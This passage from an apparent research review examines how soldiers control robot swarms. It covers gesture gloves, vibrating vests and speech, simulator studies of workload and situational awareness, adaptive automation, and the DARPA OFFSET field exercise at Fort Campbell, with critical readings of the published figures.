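The perfect score for noticing signals excludes some equipment failures, because the researchers left the results blank when a signal was not working. The "danger area" and "double-time" signals had problems for five of the first ten soldiers. Failing to deliver a danger signal would be especially serious in combat. Soldiers gave a middling 4.2 out of 7 to the statement that the glove sent the signal easily the first time.

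Most of the benefit probably came from the vest. A button could have set off the same vibrations, and the soldier in front would have felt them just as quickly. An earlier experiment by Pettitt, Redden and Carstens, in 2006, supports this. They tested a belt with vibrating motors that an operator worked by remote control, without a glove. Soldiers learned its four signals in less than ten minutes and responded to them faster than to hand signals.

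Vibration also makes some noise. Soldiers rated the vest's noise at 3.7 on a scale from 1 (extremely noisy) to 7 (silent), which was too loud for stealth operations, according to the study. Some soldiers also had trouble feeling the signals during strenuous movement. Stronger motors would be easier to feel but also louder.

### Driving a robot with a glove

In the second part of the experiment, the soldiers drove a small tracked robot called Urbie. With the glove, they tilted the hand down to go forward and up to reverse, and bent the index or middle finger to turn left or right. They also drove it with a game controller that had thumb sticks. They steered through a zigzag, through a narrow gap and around logs, then stopped as close as possible to a post. They could see the robot at all times.

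| Result | Glove | Game controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per run | 28.9 seconds | 24.4 seconds |
| Major driving errors per run | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Minor driving errors per run | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Mental demand (1–10) | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Physical demand (1–10) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Time pressure (1–10) | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Effort (1–10) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Frustration (1–10) | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Own performance (1–10, higher is better) | 6.7 | 8.1 |

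The last six rows are NASA-TLX ratings. All six favoured the controller by a statistically significant margin, as did the number of major errors. The difference in average time was not significant, and Elliott and colleagues concluded that the two controls took similar times.

The figures for the separate runs put the glove further behind the controller than the overall averages do. The glove was slower on all seven runs, and its average times add up to 196 seconds, compared with 146 for the controller. This works out at 20.8 seconds a run for the controller, rather than the overall figure of 24.4. One faulty entry that made a single soldier's time about 100 seconds too long would account for this discrepancy. It would also explain the apparent wide spread in the overall controller times, which kept the difference between the two devices from being statistically significant.

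The same figures show that the glove's times varied more between soldiers on every separate run. This undermines the study's suggestion that the glove might be easier for novices because its times varied less.

Soldiers hit the post about three times in ten with either control. When they reversed towards the post without hitting it, they stopped about 10 centimetres away with the glove and 7 with the controller.

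Soldiers nevertheless liked the idea of a glove, mainly because it is light and leaves a hand free for a weapon. They wanted a pause button so they could relax the hand. Elliott and colleagues report in the 2016 review that robot operators who had to hold a hand steady and level were tired after 15 minutes. "Stop" received the lowest rating for ease of control, 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for "move forward". This is a serious weakness, because the glove's main advantage over speech should be in emergencies.

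Practice might narrow the gap, since many soldiers had used game controllers for years and the glove for a few minutes. The robot also had to stop before it could turn, which annoyed them with both controls. But an army choosing equipment would still have to show that extra training made the glove better than the controller its soldiers can already use.

### A finger that moves a robot arm

Hartnett, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Wearable Concepts for Gesture-Based Robot Control, Direction Localization, and Communication*, tried a newer glove with 24 officer candidates, who had to drive a robot past obstacles using its camera, then touch a target on a door with its arm. With the glove, they drove by moving two fingers up and down. The arm had three joints, like a finger, and followed the soldier's index finger, so the glove did not have to recognize separate gestures to control it. With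 the game controller, soldiers had to select each joint with a button and move it separately.

| Result (19 soldiers) | Glove | Game controller |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 97 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Time using the arm | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Distance from the centre of the target | 6.4 cm | 3.4 cm |

With the glove, controlling the arm took 14 seconds less but driving took 20 seconds more, so the whole task took slightly longer. The number of collisions with obstacles and crossed boundary lines did not differ significantly, but the glove was much less accurate. A soldier holding a camera up to a window can accept an error of several centimetres, but a bomb-disposal operator probably cannot.

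Workload ratings from 18 soldiers differed less between the glove and the controller than in 2014. The soldiers rated mental demand 6.0 with the glove and 5.4 with the controller, and effort 5.7 with the glove and 4.6 with the controller, but these differences could be due to chance. The only clear difference was in how well they thought they had done, which they rated 4.4 with the glove and 6.6 with the controller. Nine preferred the controller, eight preferred the glove, and one had no preference.

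Some of the glove's problems came from the prototype, which was made in only one size. Two unusually slow drives also explain much of why it took longer to drive with. Soldiers pressed buttons on a phone to switch between driving the robot and using its arm, so this version was not really hands-free. They watched the robot's camera feed on a small screen, and even with a lighter control, soldiers still have to look at a screen when the robot is out of sight.

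The result for the arm suggests that a glove has an advantage when the robot has parts that can copy the hand. A swarm of drones has no such parts, so a soldier who bends a finger to order a search has to remember an invented code.

### Where is the threat?

In a separate test, Hartnett and colleagues compared ways of telling a soldier where a threat was. The analysis covered twenty soldiers, who stood inside a ring of letters and always started facing north. Each received ten messages by speech, ten by vibrating belt and ten by a mixture of the two. The spoken messages were phrases like "30 metres west". The belt indicated direction by where it vibrated and distance by the number of buzzes, one for every ten metres. In the mixed version, the belt gave the direction and a voice gave the distance.

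| Result | Speech | Vibration | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 5.2 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Average direction error | 6 degrees | 5 degrees | 3 degrees |
| Average distance error | 0.5 metres | 0.9 metres | None |

The mixed version was clearly the fastest. Its advantage in direction was less certain because the three methods did not differ significantly overall. Average direction errors were small because most answers were exactly right, but each wrong answer was off by at least 45 degrees. Two soldiers had particular trouble with the spoken directions and sometimes faced the opposite way. Nobody using the mixed version got a distance wrong.

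The comparison put speech at a disadvantage, because a soldier who feels a vibration on the left side can turn left without thinking, but one who hears "west" has to work out which way that is. "On your left" might have been much quicker than "west", but the experiment did not include it. Counting buzzes would also become impractical at longer ranges, since a threat 300 metres away would need 30.

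The same method could help someone supervising a swarm. If a drone finds a person at an upper window, the belt could vibrate on that side while a voice says "person, upper floor". The soldier would know where to look without checking a screen. The system would have to track which way the soldier was facing, which the experiment avoided by starting every message from north. It would also have to handle several robots reporting at once. In the experiment, soldiers received one message at a time and had no other task.

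The test was part of a project on pointing gestures, but it measured only how well people received directions, not how accurately the glove can mark a place.

### Muscle sensors and cameras

A sleeve that picks up electrical signals from the forearm muscles can recognize hand postures without a glove. This would suit someone who already wears thick gloves, such as an astronaut or a soldier in chemical protection. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed one called BioSleeve, with eight muscle sensors and a motion sensor. Elliott and colleagues report that it recognized 17 postures with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. But only three people took part, and the developers adjusted the sleeve to each user, so a soldier could not simply use someone else's.

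Cameras on the robot can also read gestures, so the soldier need not wear anything and an enemy has no radio link to jam. But the cameras need a clear view of the soldier, which darkness, smoke, trees and walls can block, and a soldier may have to leave cover to give an order. Accuracy also depends heavily on the number of gestures. Of two camera systems for directing aircraft that Elliott and colleagues describe, one recognized 99 per cent of signals from a set of eight and the other 75 per cent from a set of 24. Both were tested indoors, under controlled lighting, with people standing still. Cameras and recognition software have improved a great deal since then, but they still cannot read a gesture when a building blocks the view.

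A combination of controls may work better than any of them alone. In a 2012 experiment by Marge and colleagues, which the 2016 review describes, 30 people directed one robot while they searched rooms. They worked faster and reported a lower workload with speech and gestures than with a tablet. A hidden experimenter carried out the commands, so the system never misunderstood a word or a gesture. The robot also announced passers-by aloud, so people did not have to watch its video. The result therefore shows the value of keeping people's eyes and hands free when recognition is perfect, but recognition will not be perfect in combat.

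### Gloves, sticks and speech compared

| | Glove | Stick on a rifle | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | A few fixed commands; directions; places if pointing works | Directions, choices from a menu, yes or no | Names, places, conditions and exceptions |
| Hands | One hand has to make the gesture | Both stay on the rifle, but one thumb has to move | Free, unless there is a microphone button |
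| Eyes | Free for simple gestures | Free for simple commands, needed for menus | Free, unless the read-back is on a display |
| Loud noise | No effect | No effect | More recognition errors; spoken replies are hard to hear |
| Need for silence | Suitable, though vibrating replies may be audible | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Accidental activation | Ordinary hand movements | Knocks and snags | Talk meant for other people |
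| Evidence | Soldiers drove one robot and signalled to each other | Indirect, from thumb sticks on game controllers | Soldiers commanded one robot; swarm tests used synthetic voices |

These strengths and weaknesses suggest giving each control a different job. The soldier could describe a search by voice, point to the building, and keep a thumb near a "halt" button. When the patrol has to be quiet, the stick or glove could start a plan prepared earlier. But every extra control adds weight, training and another way to send an order by accident. For safety, pressing "halt" should override a spoken "go", and the soldier would need to know that it does.

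### From one robot to a group

The Army wanted gloves and common controllers partly because it hoped to let one operator control several robots. In Cox (2018), *Army: Individual Soldiers Will One Day Control Swarms of Robots*, Don Sando, who directed the development of new capabilities at Fort Benning, spoke of breaking "the one-soldier, one-robot link". Officials there had tested about three controllers that could each run both air and ground robots. Sando also recognized that soldiers would need training as well as a controller, because leading dozens of robots is a different skill from operating one.

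The glove experiments provide little evidence about that skill. When a soldier drives one robot in plain view, he can immediately see a misread gesture as a wrong turn and correct it. A misread group order may go unnoticed for minutes. If the glove sends "surround" instead of "search", the drones will still take off and head for the right house. A control that is reliable enough for steering may therefore be too unreliable for choosing tactics.

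A group order also needs more information, because the soldier has to indicate which robots should act, what they should do and where. If each of these takes one gesture and the system recognises 94 per cent of gestures correctly, it would get all three right only 83 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Asking the soldier to confirm the order would catch some mistakes but require another gesture.

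Software can simplify the operator's orders. The 2016 review by Elliott and colleagues describes a glove used to direct several robots that stayed together by following rules about distance. The operator could move the group without steering each robot. This is a promising use for a small set of gestures, but it suits moving a group better than giving robots separate tasks, such as sending two ground robots into a house while the drones watch different windows.

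Even a perfect glove or stick would only help an operator give commands faster. An operator with several robots also has to decide which one needs help and what to do about it. Neither Army experiment measured these decisions, because the operator had only one robot.

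## Simulator studies of workload and situational awareness

In a simulator, researchers can give one person a whole swarm, repeat the same failure for every participant, and pause the action to ask what the person knows. Studies of this kind generally find that ordering a group is easier than steering its members. They also show that operators can lose track of their robots while the mission seems to go well, and that operators' ratings of how hard the task felt often don't reveal this. But most participants have been students or online volunteers, and most sessions have lasted only minutes.

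### Measuring what an operator knows

The more objective way to measure situational awareness is to freeze the simulation, hide the screens and ask questions with right answers, such as how many drones have stopped working. Researchers call this the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The alternative, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people afterwards how much the situation demanded of them, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The usual score is:

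Awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART does not interrupt the task, but people who are confidently wrong can score high on it. A demanding task also lowers the score by definition, even for someone who fully understands the situation. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which SAGAT measured what people knew, while SART was closer to a measure of how confident they felt.

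### When robots join or drop out

Drones break down, run low on battery and get shot at, so an operator seldom supervises the same number for long. Hunt and colleagues used their seven-second clips, in which one drone vanishes, to test whether a recent change in swarm size affects how hard the next few seconds feel. After each clip, participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

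The first experiment had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm gained two drones, lost two or stayed the same size. The second had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16 drones between clips. Hunt and colleagues always compared clips with the same number of drones, for example a 10-drone clip that followed a 12-drone clip and a 10-drone clip that followed another 10-drone clip.

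After the swarm lost two drones, people generally rated their workload as high as or higher than when its size had not changed. After it gained two, they rated their workload the same or lower, as if the smaller swarm had eased them in. After changes of four, this easing-in effect remained, but the workload carried over from a larger swarm had begun to fade. After changes of eight or more, both effects were gone. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, but after a change of eight, people were less accurate if the swarm had grown and more accurate if it had shrunk.

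Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change resets the operator's mind. They had predicted that larger jumps would push workload ratings further from the baseline, but the opposite happened, so the reset idea still needs to be tested. For the small changes, people may instead have given a rating close to their previous one. Someone who had just rated 12 drones a 5 might also give 10 drones a 5, while someone who had just rated 8 drones a 3 might give 10 drones a 3. This would produce both effects without any leftover mental effort. The differences were modest, and the paper presents them with error bars but no significance tests.

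If the leftover workload is real, an operator whose swarm shrinks from 12 drones to 10 should not immediately get another task, even though there are fewer drones to watch. Software that estimates workload by counting robots would also underestimate it just after a loss. Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add robots in small steps and to use larger changes to clear the leftover workload. A swarm could, for example, recall four tired drones together instead of one at a time. Operators have less control over when the enemy shoots drones down. Participants described large increases as stressful and were less accurate after them.

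The experiment left out most of what makes losing a drone difficult. The swarm changed size between clips, so participants never had to find out what had happened to the missing drones or how their work would be covered. In the field, a loss can make the operator busier, because it may leave a door unguarded or reveal where the enemy is. The analysis also assumed that only the previous clip mattered, so it cannot show whether workload builds up over a long run of losses. Participants only watched the swarm. An operator who gives orders might recover faster because they can respond to the change, or more slowly because they have to rewrite the plan.

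One design option is to use an order that still works when robots are lost, like the tablet drawings that work for any number of robots. *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two players use such drawings to command swarms that capture each other's robots, so both teams change size constantly. The paper includes no measurements of players' workload, so it cannot show whether the drawings make losses easier to handle.

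### Sharing control under pressure

*Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, by Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment at Northwestern University in which participants had their own task while drones helped them, which is closer to a soldier's position. Sixteen people collected treasure in a virtual city while three pursuers tried to catch them. Three drones searched for people and marked them on a small map for three seconds, but could not tell a pursuer from a passer-by. Participants walked with a controller in one hand and gave the drones orders on a touch tablet with the other.

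Each participant played ten five-minute rounds, each with either no drones or one of four kinds of drone control. The four kinds were drawing a route for each drone, shading areas for the whole group to search, leaving everything to the software, and sharing control with the software. Under shared control, the drones gave equal weight to the areas the participant had shaded and to the software's priorities, which were the participant's blind spots and places where a drone had detected someone.

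People gave significantly fewer orders under shared control than when they drew routes or shaded areas without the software's help. Whether shared control also improved their scores depended on experience. The eight participants who had played at least 1,000 hours of video games scored slightly higher with it, though this could be chance. The eight novices scored highest when the drones were fully autonomous, but only the difference from drawing routes was statistically significant, and the control method had no significant effect on their scores overall.

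The novices may have had no attention to spare, since a pursuer could catch them while they were giving an order. Popović and colleagues suggest that gamers are used to reasoning quickly about uncertain information and computer-controlled characters. Full autonomy also suited the drones' job, which was to find people near the player. The drones had no information about where the treasure was, and they would have been less useful in a game that required predicting the player's next move.

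People did not always prefer the controls they performed best with. Almost everyone in the Northwestern study liked shading areas, and only one novice preferred to give no orders. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) had 24 people herd 25 simulated animals with a robot "sheepdog", either steering it by joystick or pressing a button for a manoeuvre such as circling left or driving the flock forward. With the buttons, people penned an average of 20 animals in 90 seconds, twice as many as with the joystick. Their NASA-TLX workload was also lower, at 9.7 on a 21-point scale compared with 11.9 for the joystick. Yet 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two.

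Their wish for a combination was sensible, because loose flocks sometimes split and one participant complained that the dog's automatic circles were too tight. Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019), in *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, found the same need in a laboratory where ten people used real robots to move an object across the floor. When they could only direct up to four robots one by one, they needed a median of 52 interactions. When they could also drag a virtual copy of the object to its destination and leave the rest to the robots, the median was one. But in a separate test with two objects and five robots, the second object usually stayed where it was until a person reassigned robots to it.

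### Groups and icons on the display

When a swarm is large, a display of every drone's position, battery and task shows more than an operator can read. A display that shows only the group is easier to read but can hide a fault. If nine drones are searching and a tenth is circling uselessly, the group's average position and progress still look normal. Hunt and colleagues note that summaries such as heatmaps can lower workload, but that operators often need to see individual robots to diagnose faults. Ahlskog (2024) found that a heatmap-guided display for search and rescue with several drones reduced mental load and increased trust, though greater trust is an improvement only if the heatmap is accurate.

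*FleetScape* showed how quickly awareness of individual drones can decline. Six experienced drone pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and used a three-dimensional miniature of the city to supervise simulated drones inspecting five buildings. They could steer a drone, change its route or leave it alone. Each seven-minute mission stopped three times for SAGAT questions.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
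|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row is the number of drones multiplied by the points each inspected. With 15 drones, the fleet inspected more than twice as many points as with five, but the pilots knew much less about which drones had stopped and why, so output alone would have made supervision look better than it was. Most of the loss in awareness came between five and 10 drones. The smaller decline in work per drone at 15 may have little to do with the pilots, since the buildings had only 532 points and the fleet was running out of points to inspect.

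With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the plan, but with 15 they tended to respond to alerts and otherwise let the software run. One described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of positions, progress, warning sounds and batteries. Two asked for the drones to be grouped, for example by building, so that they could monitor and command each group as a unit. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only six pilots. Satellite-navigation failures also increased with the number of drones, so drone count was not the only difference between the conditions.

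An earlier version of the display in *FleetScape* followed whichever drone the pilot selected, zooming in and turning the map automatically. Pilots could take control faster but said they lost sight of the wider mission, so the team replaced this with a gentler zoom and a marker above the selected drone. A soldier's display would need similar care, because soldiers are most likely to forget the other drones when one has a problem.

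### Watching the robots and the surroundings

Transparent augmented-reality glasses draw the robots' positions over the real view, so they seem to remove the need to look down at a screen. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) tested such glasses in a cluttered room set up like a collapsed building. Thirty people tracked what a four-legged robot found, half with the glasses and half with the same information on a phone. During the task, a toy car crossed their path, an obstacle hung at head height and a stranger walked in. The researchers stopped the task at these moments and asked participants about both the robot and the room.

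The glasses helped people locate the robot. At the first stop, 13 of 15 people with glasses knew where it was, compared with 7 of 15 with phones. But people with glasses were no better at judging what the robot would do next or at answering any of the nine questions about their surroundings. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they spent less time looking at the map but shifted much of that attention to the graphics floating in the room instead of the room itself.

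This result is discouraging for a soldier in the street, who can look in the right direction while focusing on a red arrow. Groups of 15 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the phone users also wore a headset so that the researchers could track their eyes. But the study does not support the idea that glasses alone would let an operator watch both the robots and the enemy.

Tactile alerts may interfere less with visual monitoring. Wang and colleagues had 18 people at Cranfield University monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants used camera views, a vibrating vest that signalled the direction of the danger, or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the cameras alone, even when they used the vest with the screens off, and reported no extra workload. The vest had an advantage because it gave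 the location directly, while people using cameras had to search four views. Awareness was measured with SART, a self-rating scale, so it is unclear whether participants knew more or only felt more confident. A vibration on the back also doesn't identify whether the approaching object is a drone or a bird.

The same study suggests that some vehicles in a mixed swarm take more effort to supervise than others. Monitoring the drone produced lower awareness scores and higher workload than monitoring the car. Threats could come from eight positions on the ground for the car and from 14 positions at three heights for the drone. Low awareness and high workload are linked partly because both questionnaires include questions about how demanding the task was. Still, two drones might plausibly occupy an operator more than two ground robots, because the operator has to look up and down as well as around.

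### Less work and less awareness

Suppose the software handles every problem for half an hour, and then a robot reports a fault that the software cannot fix. The operator has had no reason to keep track of where each robot is, and has to find out before helping. An operator who had been assigning the robots all along would already know most of this, but would have been busier.

Hussein and Abbass link this loss of awareness to the low arousal that comes with having very little to do. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a paper from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, warns that relieving operators of immediate demands can reduce their awareness and their ability to recover control later. However, Ernst and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 27 papers in which Hocraffer and Nam concluded that more automation in the swarm seemed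 to improve both workload and awareness.

These findings can both be right. An operator who no longer has to steer five robots has more attention for what they are finding, but may stop looking if there is nothing left to decide. When awareness is measured also matters, because automation may leave people better informed during normal running, with the harm appearing only when it fails. The experiments with simulated swarms in this section are poorly suited to finding that harm, because they lasted between seven seconds and seven minutes at a stretch, which is too short for operators to become bored. A better test would run quietly for an hour, introduce a fault without an alarm and measure how long the operator took to notice.

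Workload scores can miss large differences in awareness. In Qu and colleagues' study, the two groups reported similar workload on every NASA-TLX scale, although nearly twice as many people with glasses could locate the robot. Workload can also mislead a supervisor about performance. In *Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training* (2026), some trainee pilots flew accurately despite a high workload, while others with a moderate workload strayed further from what the exercise required.

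In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language-model planner while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. These signals were comparatively stable during tasks that needed little from the operator. Such stability is ambiguous, because the operator could have everything under control or could have stopped paying attention.

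### Systems that respond to the operator's workload

Researchers hope to manage the trade-off by changing the amount of automation during the mission. Sensors record signals such as heart rate, eye movements or brain activity, and software uses them to estimate the operator's workload and applies a rule to choose what to change. If the estimate is high, the system might hold back routine reports or reassign a stuck robot itself. If it is low, the system might hand a task back to keep the operator involved. *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Abioye, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) proposes a swarm interface of this kind that would measure brain activity with near-infrared light.

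The principle has worked in simple laboratory tasks. Hussein and colleagues describe an experiment in which software used the ratio of faster to slower brain waves to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. People with this system performed better, reported less workload, and were better at noticing unusual sounds while tracking than the control groups.

A swarm operator's workload is harder to estimate. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used motion, heart, eye, muscle and sound sensors to record people doing NASA computer tasks that stood in for supervising robots. To train the prediction software, the researchers needed a correct workload value for every moment. Workload can't be measured directly, so they used values from another model, which calculated how demanding the tasks should be. Software trained this way learns to predict the expected difficulty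 of a task, which a particular operator may find much easier or harder than expected.

Body signals may also respond too slowly to track sudden changes in workload. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) kept each level of workload constant for five minutes to give these signals time to respond. In the field, ten robots may report at once and the crisis may be over in 30 seconds. Speech is a convenient signal because the operator already wears a microphone, but it is unavailable when a patrol is keeping silent.

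Physiological measures of workload can also fail outside simple tests. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 14 experienced F-16 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots' reported mental effort rose during the mission, but brain, heart and skin measurements explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in it. This suggests that a system tuned on students doing computer tasks could badly misjudge a trained operator. It does not prove that such measurements are useless, because the pilots differed a lot from one another and the tasks may have been too similar in difficulty.

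Even a correct estimate does not determine what the system should do next. Vogl points out that the same reading may come from workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor, and that an intervention can itself interrupt and confuse the operator. If the system hides routine reports from a busy soldier, it may hide the one that explains the crisis. Vogl recommends allowing such systems to do nothing, and giving them more power to act only where the evidence is stronger. Delaying a battery report is easy to undo, but taking over target selection because the operator seems overloaded would remove the person from the decisions when they are most difficult.

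### Students, volunteers and soldiers

Soldiers could do better or worse than the people in these studies. They can train for months, whereas Popović and colleagues' participants had at least an hour and Hunt and colleagues' had a five-minute video and a short practice. But the volunteers were in no danger. Missing a vanished drone carried no penalty, and being caught by a virtual pursuer meant losing three points. The results therefore cannot show whether a frightened soldier would stop checking the robots, believe every alert or ignore them all, or how soldiers would perform after two nights without sleep.

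Comparisons between control methods probably carry over to soldiers better than absolute numbers do. Soldiers would probably not find it easier to steer ten robots separately than to give them all one order. But comparisons can also depend on the operator. In the Northwestern study, shared control suited experienced gamers and full autonomy suited novices, so a recruit and a sergeant might need different settings on the same equipment.

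Bad results are also more informative than good ones. If experienced pilots in a quiet room lose track of the condition of ten drones, a soldier under fire is unlikely to do better with the same display, whereas success by the pilots would have been weak evidence that the soldier could manage it. Researchers cannot put participants under real fire, but they could do what none of these studies did and repeat the tests with infantry at the end of a night march, with blank rounds going off and a street to watch.

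## Field exercises with about 100 robots

The most detailed field evidence on single-operator control comes from Fort Campbell, a US Army base on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. In November 2021, two commanders took turns directing a mixed swarm through a mock town there while sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing and voice. The researchers estimated that the commanders were overloaded about 3 per cent of the time, and concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots. In their data, one trained person directed more than 70 real robots in a shift. The total reaches 100 only if virtual robots are included, and a large crew did much of the work.

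### The mock town

The exercise was the last in the OFFSET programme, which aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 robots. Two teams took part, one led by the defence company Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman. Adams and her co-authors belonged to the Raytheon team, which built CCAST.

CCAST's robots were small commercial models that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags that DARPA had put on walls, roofs and boxes. The tags had patterns that a cheap camera can read easily, and each stood for something such as a civilian, an enemy fighter, a bomb or a piece of intelligence. Some tags could interact with the robots by Bluetooth. A hostile tag could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it, and a robot with the right payload could disable a hostile tag.

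### The view from the headset

*Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the commander's controls. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town with the robots moving around it. The left-hand controller turned, enlarged or moved the model, and an X-ray view showed the inside of buildings. Pointing the right-hand controller at a robot showed its battery level, payload, connection and current task. Robots on the same task appeared as one group. A panel on the commander's left listed the tactics under way, and one on the right listed the hazards found.

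The commander saw very little raw data. Each robot read the tags with its own computer and, as a Raytheon engineer told Popular Science, sent back a notification instead of a picture. The interface then placed an icon on the model and hid less important icons. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor, the network could carry few of them, and robots kept losing contact. The commander therefore never had to judge from a blurred picture whether someone was a fighter or a civilian.

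With two clicks, one on a building and one on a tactic, the commander could send five drones to survey the building. The commander could also draw an area or a route for the robots.

### From one button to single robots

Each mission began with a prepared plan, which the team had usually tested in simulation. The plan appeared above the model as a tree with covered red buttons, and pressing one could send groups of robots to a whole district of the town. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that launching a plan hardly changed the commander's workload. One of the commanders agreed that it took little work but described high anxiety, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences.

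After a launch, the commander may do best to leave the swarm alone for a while. Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm can do better if its operator gives it time to settle into a task. When dozens of robots left the launch area together, many blocked each other's paths, but they could often get clear by themselves. If a drone stayed stuck, the commander could order a "nudge", which made it climb before planning a new route.

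Software also handled other routine jobs, such as replacing drones with low batteries. Drones returned without an order when they had finished their tasks, and ground robots disabled by a hostile tag drove to the medic if the swarm had found one. Adams argues that such behaviour makes a large swarm manageable, because the commander does not have to attend to each robot even once every ten minutes.

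The later parts of a mission were harder and, Walker and colleagues report, "often devolved" into directing robots one by one as communications and automation failed. The remaining targets also required precision. One commander described placing a waypoint within about 60 centimetres of where a tag should be, while allowing for errors in the robot's reported position. Early in a mission, the effort of giving orders therefore depended little on the size of the swarm, but towards the end it grew with the number of robots that needed individual help.

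Commanders issued an average of 147 tactics per shift at Fort Campbell, compared with 33 at an exercise in 2020. Walker and colleagues attribute the increase to improvements that made orders quicker to give. Over a two-and-a-half-hour shift, 147 tactics is about one a minute, which would leave a soldier on foot little time to watch the street.

### Estimating workload from the body

Adams and colleagues fitted the commander with a microphone to record speech and a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture. They also had a noise meter on the table. The software divided workload into five parts: mental, physical, hearing, speech and visual. It estimated mental, physical and hearing workload every five seconds from the previous 30 seconds of data, and speech workload every second. It then weighted the five parts equally and converted the total to a 100-point scale. A score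 of 60 or more counted as overload, and a score of 25 or less as underload.

The researchers had trained the software in a laboratory on people doing NASA computer tasks that simulate supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft. They could not prepare a version for the swarm because the exercise changed too much from shift to shift.

The researchers also had to replace a lot of missing data. They could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so they used an average from the model of a person supervising one aircraft. The missing measurement is a serious gap because one of the commanders attributed 35 per cent of their workload to vision, more than to any other component.

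The noise meter stopped working during every shift because of a factory setting. It recorded some good readings in five shifts, but these made up only 22 per cent of the data points for those shifts. The researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. The software used noise to estimate both mental workload and hearing, so these values affected both estimates. Speech data were also missing for several shifts.

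Adams and colleagues argue that leaving out the missing parts would have understated total workload, and that an average is a reasonable substitute because all five parts are unlikely to peak together. But a fixed average cannot rise when the display fills with robots and warnings, which is when visual workload is likely to be highest.

Even a small error in the estimates could change how many reach 60. In the shift on 16 November, they averaged 50.5 with a standard deviation of 6.3, and 7.7 per cent reached 60. If they followed a bell curve and were all five points too low, the true share would be about 24 per cent. With five equally weighted parts, underestimating visual workload by 25 points would make the overall estimate five points too low.

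Some workload estimates were probably too high. The same commander's physical workload score twice passed 60, although the commander was not moving enough to explain it. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress and fatigue, which affect the heart and breathing. Important visitors were watching for part of that shift, so some of the apparent overload may have been nervousness.

### Three per cent of the time, in short bursts

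The software classed 377 of its 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent, as overload. The published figure of 3.2 per cent comes from dividing 377 by the number of normal estimates. At one estimate every five seconds, the 377 estimates represent about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours.

Adams and colleagues also write that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently". There were many crossings, but they were short. Eight of the 12 shifts included at least one, and the longest crossing lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams describes the overload as lasting "just for a few minutes at a time".

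Some periods were more difficult than the overall average suggests. On 16 November, DARPA's visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. The commander was overloaded for 16 per cent of that time and 5 per cent of the rest. Commanders usually waited for blocked robots to free themselves, but this one began giving extra orders within minutes to get the swarm moving.

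The highest score of the exercise, 70, came at 10:07 that morning, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still stuck above the launch area and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been hit. The longest overload of the shift lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came while the commander was finding out how many robots still worked and how many needed new batteries. This fits Olsen and Wood's finding that giving the command is a minor part of dealing with a robot.

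The longest overload of the exercise came the next day, while the commander was trying to send orders to 30 virtual robots through a failing system. Later in that shift, the team launched real robots in gusty winds, and some older drones began falling. The display had stopped updating, so the commander could not start recalling them until about six minutes after the launch. In both cases, the failing system probably added more to the commander's workload than the number of robots did.

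### How hard it felt

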